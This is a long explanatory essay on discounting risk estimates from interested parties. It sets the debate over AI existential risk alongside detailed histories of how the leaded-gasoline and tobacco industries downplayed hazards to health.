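# Industry incentives to understate technological risk, from tobacco and leaded gasoline to AI

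## What does it mean to discount a risk estimate because of who gives it?

Companies that sell a hazardous product often know more about the hazard than anyone outside, and they lose money if the public fears it. Cigarette and leaded gasoline makers, whose conduct is well documented, told the public that their products were safer than the companies' own evidence suggested. Artificial intelligence now raises a similar suspicion. Some researchers, and the heads of some AI companies, think that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, which is usually called existential risk. Other people put the chance close to zero or consider the question too speculative to act on. Many people on both sides who give public estimates stand to gain if others believe them.

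A person or body in that position is an interested party, meaning that it gains or loses money, power or standing depending on which estimate other people accept. Adversarial discounting means giving a claim less weight because its source would gain from our believing it, whether or not the claim is true. People routinely do this with used-car dealers and with witnesses related to the accused. In arguments about AI, people often combine it with a philosophical puzzle about a robbery.

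### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagined a mugger who stops the mathematician Blaise Pascal in a dark alley but has left the gun at home. The mugger instead offers to repay Pascal many times over tomorrow if he hands over his wallet, which holds 10 livres. Pascal refuses, so the mugger claims magical powers and offers happiness in place of money. Pascal thinks there is about one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger both has such powers and will keep a promise to use them. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Multiplying the reward by its probability gives 100 expected days in return for one. Pascal always chooses the act with the highest expected value and can find no flaw in the calculation, so he hands over the wallet. Bostrom credits the name of the puzzle to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer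 on AI risk who had posed it on a blog in 2007.

Pascal has good reason to distrust the mugger from the start. Somebody who wants a wallet will promise magic whether or not the magic exists, so the promise is almost no evidence that it does. But Pascal's estimate of one in 10 quadrillion already includes this distrust, and the mugger gets around it by naming a bigger reward.

One response to the mugger, which *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* attributes to Peter Baumann, is to let the probability of honesty fall as the promise grows. Pascal does this early in the dialogue, giving the mugger one chance in 1,000 of repaying 100 livres and a much smaller chance of repaying 20,000. The same post objects that magic could supply a vast reward as easily as a small one, so the size of the promise should make no difference once magic is considered possible. This objection seems too quick,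 because a liar can name any figure and will pick whichever works, so an enormous promise is at least some evidence of a lie.

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* is a sequel set in a pub. The mugger hands a descendant of Pascal some published research implying that ten quadrillion people could live in the future. The mugger then claims that a plague will end humanity unless Pascal buys the mugger a pint, because the brewery also makes vaccines and is £2 short on its electricity bill. Pascal gives this story a one in a quadrillion chance of being true, so buying the pint would save ten lives on average. The research might be a forgery, so Pascal looks it up online, finds that it is genuine and accepts the figures. Pascal discounts the plague story, which can't be checked and rests on the mugger's word alone, observing that strangers in pubs "are seldom reliable sources of geopolitical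 knowledge".

### The charge against advocates

Advocates, meaning people who think existential risk from AI is high enough to demand action now, can look a little like the mugger because they describe an immense loss and ask for money to prevent it. The journalist Dylan Matthews made this comparison in 2015 in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity*, written after a conference of effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good with a given sum. Matthews also questioned their motives, arguing that the movement's ideas increasingly reflected the "class position and interests" of its members. In his account, computer scientists had persuaded one another that the best way to save the world was to fund computer science.

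Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI, was blunter in a June 2023 essay on the firm's site, a16z. He borrowed a distinction that economists use for campaigns such as American Prohibition, between "Baptists", who sincerely want a restriction, and "bootleggers", who want it because it will make them money. He considered most professional AI safety researchers bootleggers, writing that they "are paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately". A newer version of the argument is about who funds the warnings. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that allies of Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, back organizations that warn of the technology's harms.

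*A response to Matthews on AI Risk* complained that critics dismiss advocates either way, as uninformed if they aren't computer scientists and as self-serving if they are. One reader added that "self-serving" would also fit people who work on global poverty or animal welfare, since they too promote the cause they have joined.

The comparison with the mugger is also weak because the probabilities involved are not tiny. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes asking people who work in AI safety for their probability of human extinction within ten years. They answered 10%, 20%, 50%, and occasionally 99%, and nobody defended the work by multiplying a sextillionth by the size of the future. The essay's own figure is about 1%. A reader objected that the risk may be large while any one person's influence on it is minute. That is a reasonable point, but *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* had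 already quoted the answer that a volunteer on a US presidential campaign has between one chance in 100,000 and one in 10 million of changing the result, and few people consider campaigning a case of Pascal's mugging.

Skeptics who use the word "Pascalian", however, are often objecting to policy based on percentages that come from somebody's judgment, with no track record behind them. Pointing out that the percentages are large doesn't answer this objection. A speaker's interests also matter most for such estimates, because a judgment can drift toward what suits the person making it far more easily than a count of deaths can.

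### Flipping the sign

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on catastrophic risks. According to Hadshar and the institute, it ran from June to October and included 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for people with unusually good records of prediction. The superforecasters thought extinction from AI was far less likely than the AI experts did.

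When readers argued over this gap online the following year, one said that AI safety workers had a "giant financial and status incentive" to inflate the danger. Another found this baffling, since safety research is an unlikely way to get rich. In a further reply, a reader argued that one could just as well say that AI developers benefit from playing down the risk, because their profits and reputation depend on it. The reader objected that this kind of explanation is "so easy to vary", since it can be reversed to discredit the other side or applied in the same way to nuclear war or climate change. Motivated reasoning might still play some part, the reader added, but they wanted further evidence before believing so.

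This reply is only that incentives alone explain very little about who is right. It doesn't accuse developers of anything, though people sometimes use it to argue for more than it supports. The tournament's results also had other possible explanations. About 42% of the experts had been to effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the two groups may have already differed for reasons unrelated to salary. Estimates also depended heavily on how questions were worded, and one change of phrasing moved the general public's median estimate of extinction risk from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

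The computer scientist Yampolskiy did make the accusation in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which surveys the reasons people dismiss AI risk and gives a prominent place to conflict of interest. Yampolskiy argues that AI researchers and executives have careers, funding and stock options that depend on unobstructed development, and that they fear a first concession could lead to a moratorium. The paper compares them to tobacco representatives, who assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe and not addictive, and to oil companies, which dismissed worries about the climate "despite knowing better". Yampolskiy thinks any ethics panel would flag AI developers' conflict of interest.

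It is hard to dispute that AI developers have the tobacco industry's reasons to mislead. But Yampolskiy cites no internal memo or skewed study from an AI company, so the passage leaves open whether they have done so. The comparison also relies on hindsight. The tobacco companies' assurances look damning because medical research independently established that smoking causes cancer. Yampolskiy conceded in 2021 that the evidence was weaker for superintelligent systems, which nobody could yet test.

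### Symmetry, asymmetry and truth

Arguments like Yampolskiy's tend to carry several claims at once, and a good deal of the quarrel comes from sliding between them.

The *symmetry claim* is that self-interest is a reason to discount both sides' estimates: if a safety researcher's salary is a reason for doubt, so is an investor's portfolio. To support it, one only has to show that people on each side gain when others believe them, and that such gains generally bias what people say. The first is easy to show. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counted $72.3 million of spending by AI-focused political committees on the 2026 US midterm elections, of which $27.9 million came from the anti-regulation side and $44.4 million from groups that favor safety rules or oppose the industry on populist grounds. Some of the money pays for accusations of self-interest. According to Model Republic's *Who paid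 right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, companies or groups likely paid more than 80 influencers to promote largely pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers".

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, examined over 10,000 posts from a burst of attacks on safety groups in September 2026. Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts with ties to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House, though plenty also came from people with no known ties. Johnston concluded that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets", and granted that well-funded safety groups deserve skepticism too. This is almost exactly the symmetry claim, and it also applies to Johnston, who runs a watchdog group that monitors AI companies.

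The stronger *asymmetry claim* is that the low estimates of developers and investors deserve a larger discount than the high estimates of advocates. Establishing this requires comparing how much each side stands to gain, how often firms in a similar position understated a hazard, and how often campaigners warned of hazards that later evidence showed to be absent or negligible. Showing that both sides have interests is not enough. Evidence that a company's staff privately rate the danger higher than the company does in public would also strongly support the claim.

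AI developers may not gain from low risk estimates at all. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes two other motives that critics suggest: saying a product could kill everyone makes it sound powerful and therefore worth buying, and frightened governments may let only a few large firms build it. If any of this is right, the asymmetry claim has to be based on what a particular firm gains from a particular statement, because the industry does not have a single interest.

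Alexander thinks these stories are false and proposes two checks that would be useful against any charge of motive. The first is to ask people who have no stake. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without a company affiliation, over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The second is to find out what the speaker believed before acquiring the stake. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was debating in 2013 how to handle the danger from superintelligence, before the company existed and before working in the technology industry. The stake therefore did not create the belief, though it may have influenced it since. This check should protect skeptics too. Alexander mentions in an aside that Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company, but it would be fairer to ask what LeCun thought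 before founding it.

The *truth claim* is that the risk is in fact high. It needs evidence about what AI systems can do, how they behave in tests, and whether their makers can control them. AI could turn out to be harmless even if interest distorts both sides' estimates, and developers' more than advocates'. The risk could also be high even if every advocate were a fraud. Someone who reasons that tobacco companies lied, that AI companies have the same motive, and that AI is therefore probably deadly is mistakenly using evidence for the symmetry claim to support the truth claim.

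### Lying, selective research and self-deception

Understating a risk means giving the public a lower estimate than the evidence available to the speaker supports. A firm can do this without anyone lying, and the method matters because each one leaves different evidence.

The simplest way for a firm to understate a risk is to lie. People at the firm know about the hazard and deny it, as Yampolskiy says the oil companies did. The evidence is a gap between the hazard described by the firm's own documents or staff and the milder one in its public statements. Lawsuits and leaks are good ways to expose this gap.

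Selective research can mislead even though every published sentence may be true, because the firm decides which questions to fund, which results to release and which studies never to begin. The lead industry paid for most of the research into the health effects of leaded gasoline for decades. There may be no incriminating memo, but the distortion shows up across many studies as a funding effect, the statistical tendency of studies paid for by an interested party to reach conclusions that suit it. Studies that were never run are even harder to detect.

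Self-deception leaves the least evidence. Yampolskiy quotes Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it, and adds that people tend to expect good outcomes and to read new information as confirming their old opinions. An executive who deceives himself in this way believes the low estimate. The company's files would show sincere confidence, so finding no sign of dishonesty in them does not rule out a biased estimate.

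Advocates can overstate a risk in the same ways. But people's jobs can also match their risk estimates without anyone distorting anything, because people choose work that fits what they already believe. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that people who look at the evidence and conclude that AI will soon kill everyone tend to take jobs trying to prevent it, while people who conclude that it will merely automate programming do something else. Some sorting presumably happens at AI companies too. A poll of safety researchers or AI investors therefore selects people partly by the answer they were going to give. Working with like-minded people then strengthens their opinions. The essay notes that 50% starts to feel moderate among colleagues who say 99%.

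### Why a motive does not show that a claim is false

Judging a claim true or false solely by its source is the genetic fallacy. The maker of a malaria vaccine has a financial reason to deny that the vaccine will wipe out humanity, and the denial is correct. Makers of safe products and makers of dangerous ones both have a motive to call their products safe, so a listener cannot tell from the motive which kind of maker is speaking.

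Andreessen concedes in his a16z essay that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives". A few paragraphs later he questions the motives of AI's critics anyway, saying that their position is too extreme and unscientific to deserve the usual courtesy. In between, he makes some actual arguments, for instance that AI is not alive and so has no goals, and that the critics offer no testable hypothesis. His investments have no bearing on whether those arguments are good, because a reader can examine the premises directly. His investments would matter if he simply assured readers that the danger is negligible, because readers would then have only his judgment to go on. Most public risk estimates combine arguments with unsupported assurances.

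Discounting even a bare assurance gives a listener no reason to think the risk is high. Suppose an investor puts the risk at one in 10,000 and the listener ignores the figure completely. The listener then returns to whatever estimate they held before hearing it.

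## How did leaded gasoline stay on sale after its dangers were known?

From the 1920s to the 1960s, doctors and officials who distrusted the industry's research on leaded gasoline had few other findings to consult, so the industry's assurances were harder to dismiss.

### Why General Motors wanted lead

Tetraethyl lead is a liquid compound of lead that dissolves in gasoline. General Motors wanted it to stop engine knock, the noise a car makes when fuel burns too violently in the cylinder. Charles Kettering, GM's head of research, explained in a talk printed in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) that an engine gets more work out of each gallon if it compresses the mixture of fuel and air harder before the spark. But harder compression causes knock. Kettering's laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that adding about 3% iodine or 2% aniline stopped it, but neither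 chemical was available in large enough quantities. In December 1921 a team under Thomas Midgley tried tetraethyl lead, which worked at about one-thirteenth of 1%.

At that dose, a penny's worth of lead treated a gallon. In March 1923 Midgley calculated that GM could capture 20% of the gasoline market and make 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year (Kovarik 2005, *Ethyl*). Other additives also stopped knock. Refiners were already selling blends with benzol, a coal product now called benzene, and ethyl alcohol worked equally well at 10 to 20% of the fuel. Midgley wrote in a 1922 memo that alcohol was "of course, the fuel of the future". But stopping knock took well over a hundred times as much alcohol as lead, though the alcohol also burned as fuel.

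Scientists warned GM about tetraethyl lead before the company began selling leaded gasoline. Charles Kraus, a chemist who had worked on the compound for years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison". In 1922 the Public Health Service asked whether it might seriously threaten public health. Midgley answered that GM had given the question "very serious consideration" but had taken no experimental data. GM also approached Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and expert on poison gas, but he wanted more freedom to investigate than the company offered. Sales began in February 1923 under the name Ethyl. Needleman (1998) points out in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that the word "lead" did not appear on the label.

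### The refinery deaths of 1924

In August 1924, GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to market tetraethyl lead as a gasoline additive. DuPont, which owned part of GM, was one of its manufacturers. By that fall, seven workers had died at GM's plant in Dayton and DuPont's in New Jersey, but few outsiders had noticed. Then five men died within days at Standard's Bayway refinery, across the harbor from the New York newspapers. Time's *Science: Tetraethyl Lead* reported that only ten of the 45 men on the job had no symptoms. Concentrated tetraethyl lead attacks the brain, and some of the men snatched at imaginary insects before attendants put them in straitjackets.

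A manager at the Bayway refinery told reporters that the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard". DuPont engineers had visited the refinery a month earlier and found its precautions "grossly inadequate". Kovarik (1994), in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, counts at least 17 deaths across the three sites, while Needleman puts the number at 13 to 15.

New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline. The industry could still cite a government study. The Public Health Service had no money to investigate, so it had left the work to the Bureau of Mines, which exposed animals to exhaust from leaded fuel. On October 31, 1924, the bureau announced that the danger of lead building up in the streets was "seemingly remote". But GM had funded the study under a contract that let it control the results and when they were released. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician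 and the country's best-known authority on industrial poisons, objected that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and let no lead dust collect. She also warned the Surgeon General that GM's funding would always cast doubt on a reassuring result.

### The Surgeon General's conference

Ethyl suspended sales in early May 1925, and on May 20 Surgeon General Hugh Cumming brought more than 100 people together in Washington. He told them that no federal law let him stop the sale even if the product proved harmful.

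The two sides were closest on manufacturing. DuPont's representative admitted that men had died but said that one plant had since made about 1.75 million pounds of the compound without a serious mishap. David Edsall, dean of Harvard's school of public health, agreed that a factory could handle it with reasonable safety through constant vigilance. But he worried about exhaust and garages, where nobody could supervise the public. He thought it was already clear that a hazard existed, but not how large it was.

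Henderson estimated how much lead people would breathe in from exhaust, using the carbon monoxide he had measured in New York traffic and assuming that all the lead left the engine. He calculated that a person on a busy street would inhale about half a milligram in ten hours. A garage worker might take in 2.5 milligrams. The toxicologist he relied on thought that 1 milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning.

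Hamilton said she knew of no lead trade that anyone had made entirely safe, even under medical supervision, and she asked the chemists to find a substitute. She reminded them that Britain had replaced a poisonous varnish for warplanes during the First World War after only 12 deaths.

Speaking for the industry, Kettering argued that better fuel could raise engine efficiency by at least half. Midgley called tetraethyl lead "not so much a dangerous poison as it is a treacherous one" and blamed the carelessness of the men who handled it. Frank Howard of Standard Oil called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau replied that it was no gift to the 11 men who, by her count, had died.

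Robert Kehoe, a young Cincinnati physician whom GM had hired after the Dayton deaths, made the argument that mattered most later. He promised that distribution would stop "from that moment" if anyone showed an actual hazard, but he argued that nobody should discard such a useful material on the basis of opinions. A hospital director who had treated 49 suspected victims wanted the fuel kept off the market until somebody conclusively showed that it was not poisonous.

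Kehoe's side had some evidence from Detroit, where the health department had interviewed 170 men who had handled the fluid or the fuel for an average of 11 months. Of these, 137 had spilled it on themselves, and none had an illness that the department could link to it. Edsall had already told the conference that he gave no weight to reports that nobody had been sick, because lead accumulates slowly and most people it harms have only vague complaints. The conference asked for a committee of experts and for sales to stay suspended until the committee reported.

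### What the 1926 committee found

Howell, Chesley and colleagues had about seven months for the study reported in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926). They sent a Public Health Service team to Dayton and Cincinnati, where some drivers had used leaded fuel since 1923. The team examined 252 men for symptoms, tested their forearm strength, and measured the lead in their feces. They also counted stippled red blood cells, whose dark specks can be a sign that the body has absorbed lead. The doctors and laboratory staff did not know which men had handled leaded fuel.

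| Group | Men | Over 0.3 mg of lead per gram of fecal ash | Definite stippling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, unleaded fuel | 36 | 6% | 12% |
| Drivers, leaded fuel | 77 | 2% | 12% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, unleaded fuel | 21 | 6% | 24% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded fuel | 57 | 15% | 46% |
| Factory workers around lead dust | 61 | 83% | 93% |

Leaded fuel made no visible difference to drivers. Stippling was almost twice as common among garage workers exposed to leaded fuel as among those who were not, though one of the two groups was very small. The committee acknowledged the increase but called it slight compared with the factory workers' results, and it found no clear case of lead poisoning from the fuel. It concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that proper regulations controlled the fuel's distribution and use.

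This was a fair reading of two years' data on adult men, and the committee openly acknowledged how limited those data were. It warned that longer use might lead to "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It insisted that the investigation continue and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for funding. One member, C.-E. A. Winslow of Yale, also wanted an intensive search for less poisonous additives.

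Sales resumed, and Ethyl paid for the follow-up study. Kehoe, Thamann and colleagues (1928), in *A Study of the Health Hazards*, explained that because there was no sign of immediate danger, the industry should pay instead of the public. The Public Health Service helped plan the study and observed it. Some of the methods were careful, and the examining physicians again did not know the men's histories. But leaded fuel had spread so fast that Kehoe's team found it "practically impossible" to recruit garage mechanics who had never worked around it, and had to reuse the comparison group from 1926. In an April 1925 speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, Henderson had predicted that poisoning would come on so insidiously that nearly everyone would be using leaded fuel before the public and the government recognized the danger.

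Kehoe became medical director of Ethyl and head of the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, which Ethyl and DuPont helped to fund. Needleman describes Kehoe's position as "an almost complete monopoly" on lead data. Needleman later fought the lead industry and is not a neutral source, but a Public Health Service official also thought it extremely unusual for one small group to do all the research in a field.

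When a new Public Health Service committee reviewed the subject in 1959, it regretted that nobody had carried out the investigations recommended in 1926, and said that it could not give a conclusive answer without them. The committee considered this lack of evidence a reason for concern, but Ethyl Corporation (1959) then told the Service that its customers could now use up to 4 cubic centimeters of tetraethyl lead per gallon, about twice the average at the time.

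### Kehoe's argument

Kehoe reasoned in four steps, and his opponents eventually attacked all of them.

Kehoe began by saying that lead in the body is natural. In 1925 he had tested men from Columbus, Ohio, where nobody sold leaded gasoline, and was surprised to find lead in their excretions. Other doctors at the conference suspected a technical error, because they had rarely found lead in the normal people they tested. Kehoe later found lead in villagers outside Mexico City too, and concluded that humans had always carried it. The Columbus result, if sound, showed that people were getting lead from something other than gasoline, but not that the source was natural. American industry used lead in paint, pipes and solder, and the Mexican villagers ate from pottery that contained it.

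Kehoe next argued that the body comes to excrete as much lead as it takes in. He had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months or even years. But a body that excretes as much lead as it takes in can still hold enough from earlier exposure to do damage. Kehoe also calculated that people got about a third of a milligram a day from food and drink and only a twentieth as much from air. Midgley may have started this line of argument, since according to Howard he had talked about lead in city water from the outset.

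From this Kehoe derived a safe threshold, setting the level for poisoning at 80 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood in adults and 60 in children. Physicians would begin to notice symptoms at those levels, so the threshold did not account for harm too subtle to show up in an examination.

Kehoe thought that because the public was well below the threshold for harm, critics had to prove injury. This repeated his 1925 promise and required very little of the industry. Proving subtle harm from a substance that everyone absorbs would take large, expensive studies, and the industry was the main funder of such studies. Cigarette companies later made similar demands for proof.

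### Patterson's ice and Needleman's teeth

The first serious challenge came from outside medicine, from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. While measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, he found that lead from the air, his chemicals and his own hair was contaminating the samples. He built an ultra-clean laboratory to keep it out, which let him measure the lead in material from before industry or far away from it, including Greenland ice, deep-sea tuna and mummies from before the Iron Age.

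Patterson's measurements indicated that modern people carried about 100 times as much lead as their ancestors. He told a Senate subcommittee in 1966 that natural processes moved about 10,000 tons of lead through the environment each year, while industry released millions of tons. Patterson said the lead levels Kehoe called normal were only typical. Kehoe had compared contaminated people with other contaminated people, using contaminated instruments and chemicals.

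Patterson also doubted the threshold because he thought harm from a poison increases gradually with the dose. His figures could not settle this, since they showed how much lead people carried, not its effects on them. By his account, Ethyl representatives offered him research money to produce favorable results. After he refused, he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

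Herbert Needleman, a child psychiatrist, supplied evidence of the harm. Blood shows mainly recent exposure to lead, so in the 1970s he and his colleagues collected teeth from 2,500 schoolchildren as a record of past exposure. They found that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on every measure of school performance, even after adjusting for social class and other family differences. Such a study can't rule out every other cause, but researchers in other countries got similar results. A scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, and a law firm that represented Ethyl suggested a later misconduct inquiry. Investigators cleared him both times.

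In the mid-1970s, the average American child under six had 16.5 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood. That was about a quarter of Kehoe's threshold for children, so by his standard the average child was safe. Health officials lowered the level they considered poisoning to 40 micrograms in 1972, 25 in 1985 and 10 in the early 1990s, well below the 1970s average.

### Taking the lead out

Lead left American gasoline partly because it ruins catalytic converters. Carmakers planned to use the converters to make the deep cuts in other pollutants that the Clean Air Act of 1970 required. In December 1973, the Environmental Protection Agency added a separate limit on lead to protect health. Bridbord and Hanson (2009) describe drafting it in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. Ethyl sued and won before a panel of judges in 1974. In 1976, half a century after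 the conference, the full appeals court reversed that decision and held that the agency could act as a precaution without proof of actual harm.

In the United States, the average gallon of gasoline contained 2.2 grams of lead in 1973, and from January 1986 the limit was 0.1 grams. The country banned leaded fuel for road vehicles in 1996, and the European Union banned most of it in 2000. According to *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline for controlling other environmental pollutants*, a United Nations partnership launched in 2002 hoped to end its use in road vehicles worldwide by the end of 2008. Sales for road vehicles continued until 2021, and some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

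By 1996 the average blood lead level in the United States had fallen to 3.6 micrograms. Declines in other sources of lead could account for part of this drop, but blood lead fell in many countries as they removed lead from gasoline. In 1996 the World Bank estimated that the health care savings from switching to other fuels would be more than ten times the cost of using them. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* attributes reduced intelligence and disordered behavior in millions of children to leaded gasoline, along with early deaths from heart and kidney disease among adults.

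### Lying or self-deception?

On October 30, 1924, after five Bayway workers had died, Midgley met the press at Standard Oil's headquarters. He poured a clear liquid over his hands, held a bottle of it under his nose for about a minute, and said that breathing the fumes for a short time could not cause what had happened to the victims. He told reporters that more than 50 GM workers had been under observation for lead poisoning but did not say that he had been one of them.

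Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use Midgley in a parable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In an online supplement, *Making Sense of the Death Race*, they say that Midgley deluded himself, as enthusiastic engineers often do, and point out that he poisoned himself with the lead he called safe. They add that AI is different because several heads of AI companies openly acknowledge the danger.

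Self-delusion seems to explain only part of Midgley's behavior. He certainly knew that the concentrated fluid was dangerous, since months earlier he had told fellow chemists that dipping a finger in it could cause insomnia and hallucinations. Kovarik suspects that the liquid at the press conference was harmless glycerine, which would make the demonstration a fraud, but this is a guess. Midgley could more easily have believed that the diluted fuel was safe for the public. He had no data on this in 1922, and most later data was reassuring and paid for by his employers.

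The evidence of dishonesty is strongest on alternatives to tetraethyl lead. In April 1925 Midgley told the American Chemical Society that tetraethyl lead was the only material available to stop knock, which contradicted his private memo about alcohol from three years earlier. Kovarik says that Kettering misled the Surgeon General's conference in the same way, but the evidence in the transcript is weaker. Kettering did mention alcohol and benzol, and said only that the great bulk of ordinary gasoline could not give the same results. He did not mention that refiners could blend alcohol and benzol into ordinary gasoline.

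Historians still disagree about how much the firms knew. David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, who documented the harm to public health, wrote in 1989 that tetraethyl lead had made the modern automobile possible, which suggests that GM faced a hard choice. Kovarik thinks GM had good substitutes and knew it. He also accuses the industry of deliberate miscalculation. An Ethyl test had indicated that 70% of the lead stayed in the engine, and a member of the 1926 committee used this result to make a very low estimate of street exposure. Kovarik reasons that the Ethyl chemist must have known that engines retain less lead after a while. That is plausible, but it is an inference about what the chemist knew.

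Kehoe looks more like a case of self-deception. In 1925 he said he did not regard his data as conclusive. In 1965, when a journal asked him to review Patterson's paper, he called Patterson woefully ignorant and recommended publication so that everyone could see how wrong the paper was. In 1966 he told the Senate that there was "not the slightest evidence" that people were taking in more lead from the air, and that he had more experience in the field than anyone alive.

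## How did cigarette companies use scientific uncertainty?

Kehoe's reassurances lasted for decades partly because few people outside the lead industry were studying lead. Cigarette makers never had that advantage, since hospital, university and government scientists did most of the work linking smoking to lung cancer, and the companies could not stop them from publishing it.

### The evidence by 1953

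Lung cancer was rare in 1900, but deaths from it rose steeply over the next half century as cigarettes became popular. Several doctors compared the smoking habits of small groups of patients. In one American comparison, 14.6% of 82 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, against 23.9% of 522 men with other cancers. Doll and Hill reviewed these studies in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950) and thought that none was conclusive, though all of them found an association between smoking and lung cancer.

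Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill then reported a much larger study from London hospitals. They interviewed patients with lung cancer and similar patients with other diseases about how much they had smoked. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 other men. The same year, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published a large American study in which 96.5% of 605 men with lung cancer had been at least moderately heavy smokers for years, compared with 73.7% of other male hospital patients.

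These studies look backward from the disease, so they can go wrong if sick people remember their habits differently or if the comparison patients are unusual. Researchers therefore began prospective studies, which record how much healthy people smoke and then track who dies. Surgeon General Leroy Burney described three in *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (1959). Doll and Hill ran one in Britain, Harold Dorn ran one at the National Cancer Institute, and Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn followed 187,783 men for the American Cancer Society. None had reported results by the end of 1953, but that December Wynder, Graham and a colleague announced that mice they had painted with cigarette tar had developed skin cancer, and newspapers covered the finding.

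### The Plaza Hotel meeting

In mid-December 1953, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Nine days later, their new public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, described their trouble in a memo as "a serious problem of public relations" (PBS, *A Council of War*). The companies normally competed fiercely, and some had advertised their brands as easier on the throat. According to a 2009 D.C. Circuit appeals court ruling, *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc*, they now agreed that nobody would claim a filter or special tobacco made a brand "less likely to cause you-know-what".

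John Hill, the firm's president, advised against just denying the danger. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Hill & Knowlton*, he warned that the public would see a denial as self-interest, and thought that demanding more science would work better. Hill expected this adversarial discounting and looked for a way around it. Smokers who distrusted a cigarette company might still believe a scientist who said that nobody yet knew whether smoking was dangerous. The historian Allan Brandt, quoted in PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science*, credits Hill with the idea that the industry should become "a major sponsor of medical research". Sponsoring research also implied that the existing studies were inadequate.

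On January 4, 1954, the companies ran a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. In the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* (1954), 14 manufacturers and growers' and warehouse groups announced that they would pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". They promised to put a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity" in charge, with advice from a board of scientists who had no interest in the cigarette business. They also made four points about the evidence:

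- Research indicated many possible causes of lung cancer.
- The authorities did not agree on what the cause was.
- There was no proof that cigarette smoking was one of the causes.
- The statistics could apply equally to many other aspects of modern life, and numerous scientists questioned whether they were valid at all.

Much of this was defensible in January 1954, when scientists did disagree and the first results of the large prospective studies were still months away. The third point depends on what counts as proof. The Dutch physician Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, accepted that nobody would ever have mathematical proof that smoking caused lung cancer. He thought that action required only strong signs that smoking was an important cause and a low probability that something else was the main one. He added that every attempt to clear smoking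 had failed, and that the longer this continued, the less likely it was that some unknown factor was the main danger.

The companies also told smokers, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." This was a claim about their own beliefs, so scientific disagreement does not excuse it. The Department of Justice's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States* cites a court finding that the companies had by then documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke. A carcinogen may be present in smoke at too low a dose to cause cancer, but knowing about it makes such an unqualified reassurance hard to defend.

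### What the research committee funded

Hill & Knowlton ran the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, whose offices were one floor below its own in the Empire State Building. The committee's scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a geneticist who had led the forerunner of the American Cancer Society and who stressed the role of heredity in cancer. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the committee hired its associate director, Robert Hockett, from a foundation that the sugar industry had set up to fund research helpful to the industry.

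The committee funded research on cancer and on the body in general, but largely avoided the question that had prompted its creation, whether cigarettes caused cancer. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* quotes the industry's own law firm, Covington & Burling, which observed in 1963 that most of the research was "not designed to specifically test the anti-cigarette theory". A Liggett & Myers document from 1958 had made much the same point. Even good research of this kind could leave the public no closer to an answer, while the companies could say that research was under way and that it would be premature to draw conclusions.

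Hill & Knowlton also looked for people who doubted that smoking caused cancer and publicized them. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes* quotes an account of the firm's newsletter, which carried items such as "Lung Cancer Found in Non-Smoking Nuns". Such cases didn't refute the link between smoking and lung cancer, because nobody had argued that smoking was the only cause.

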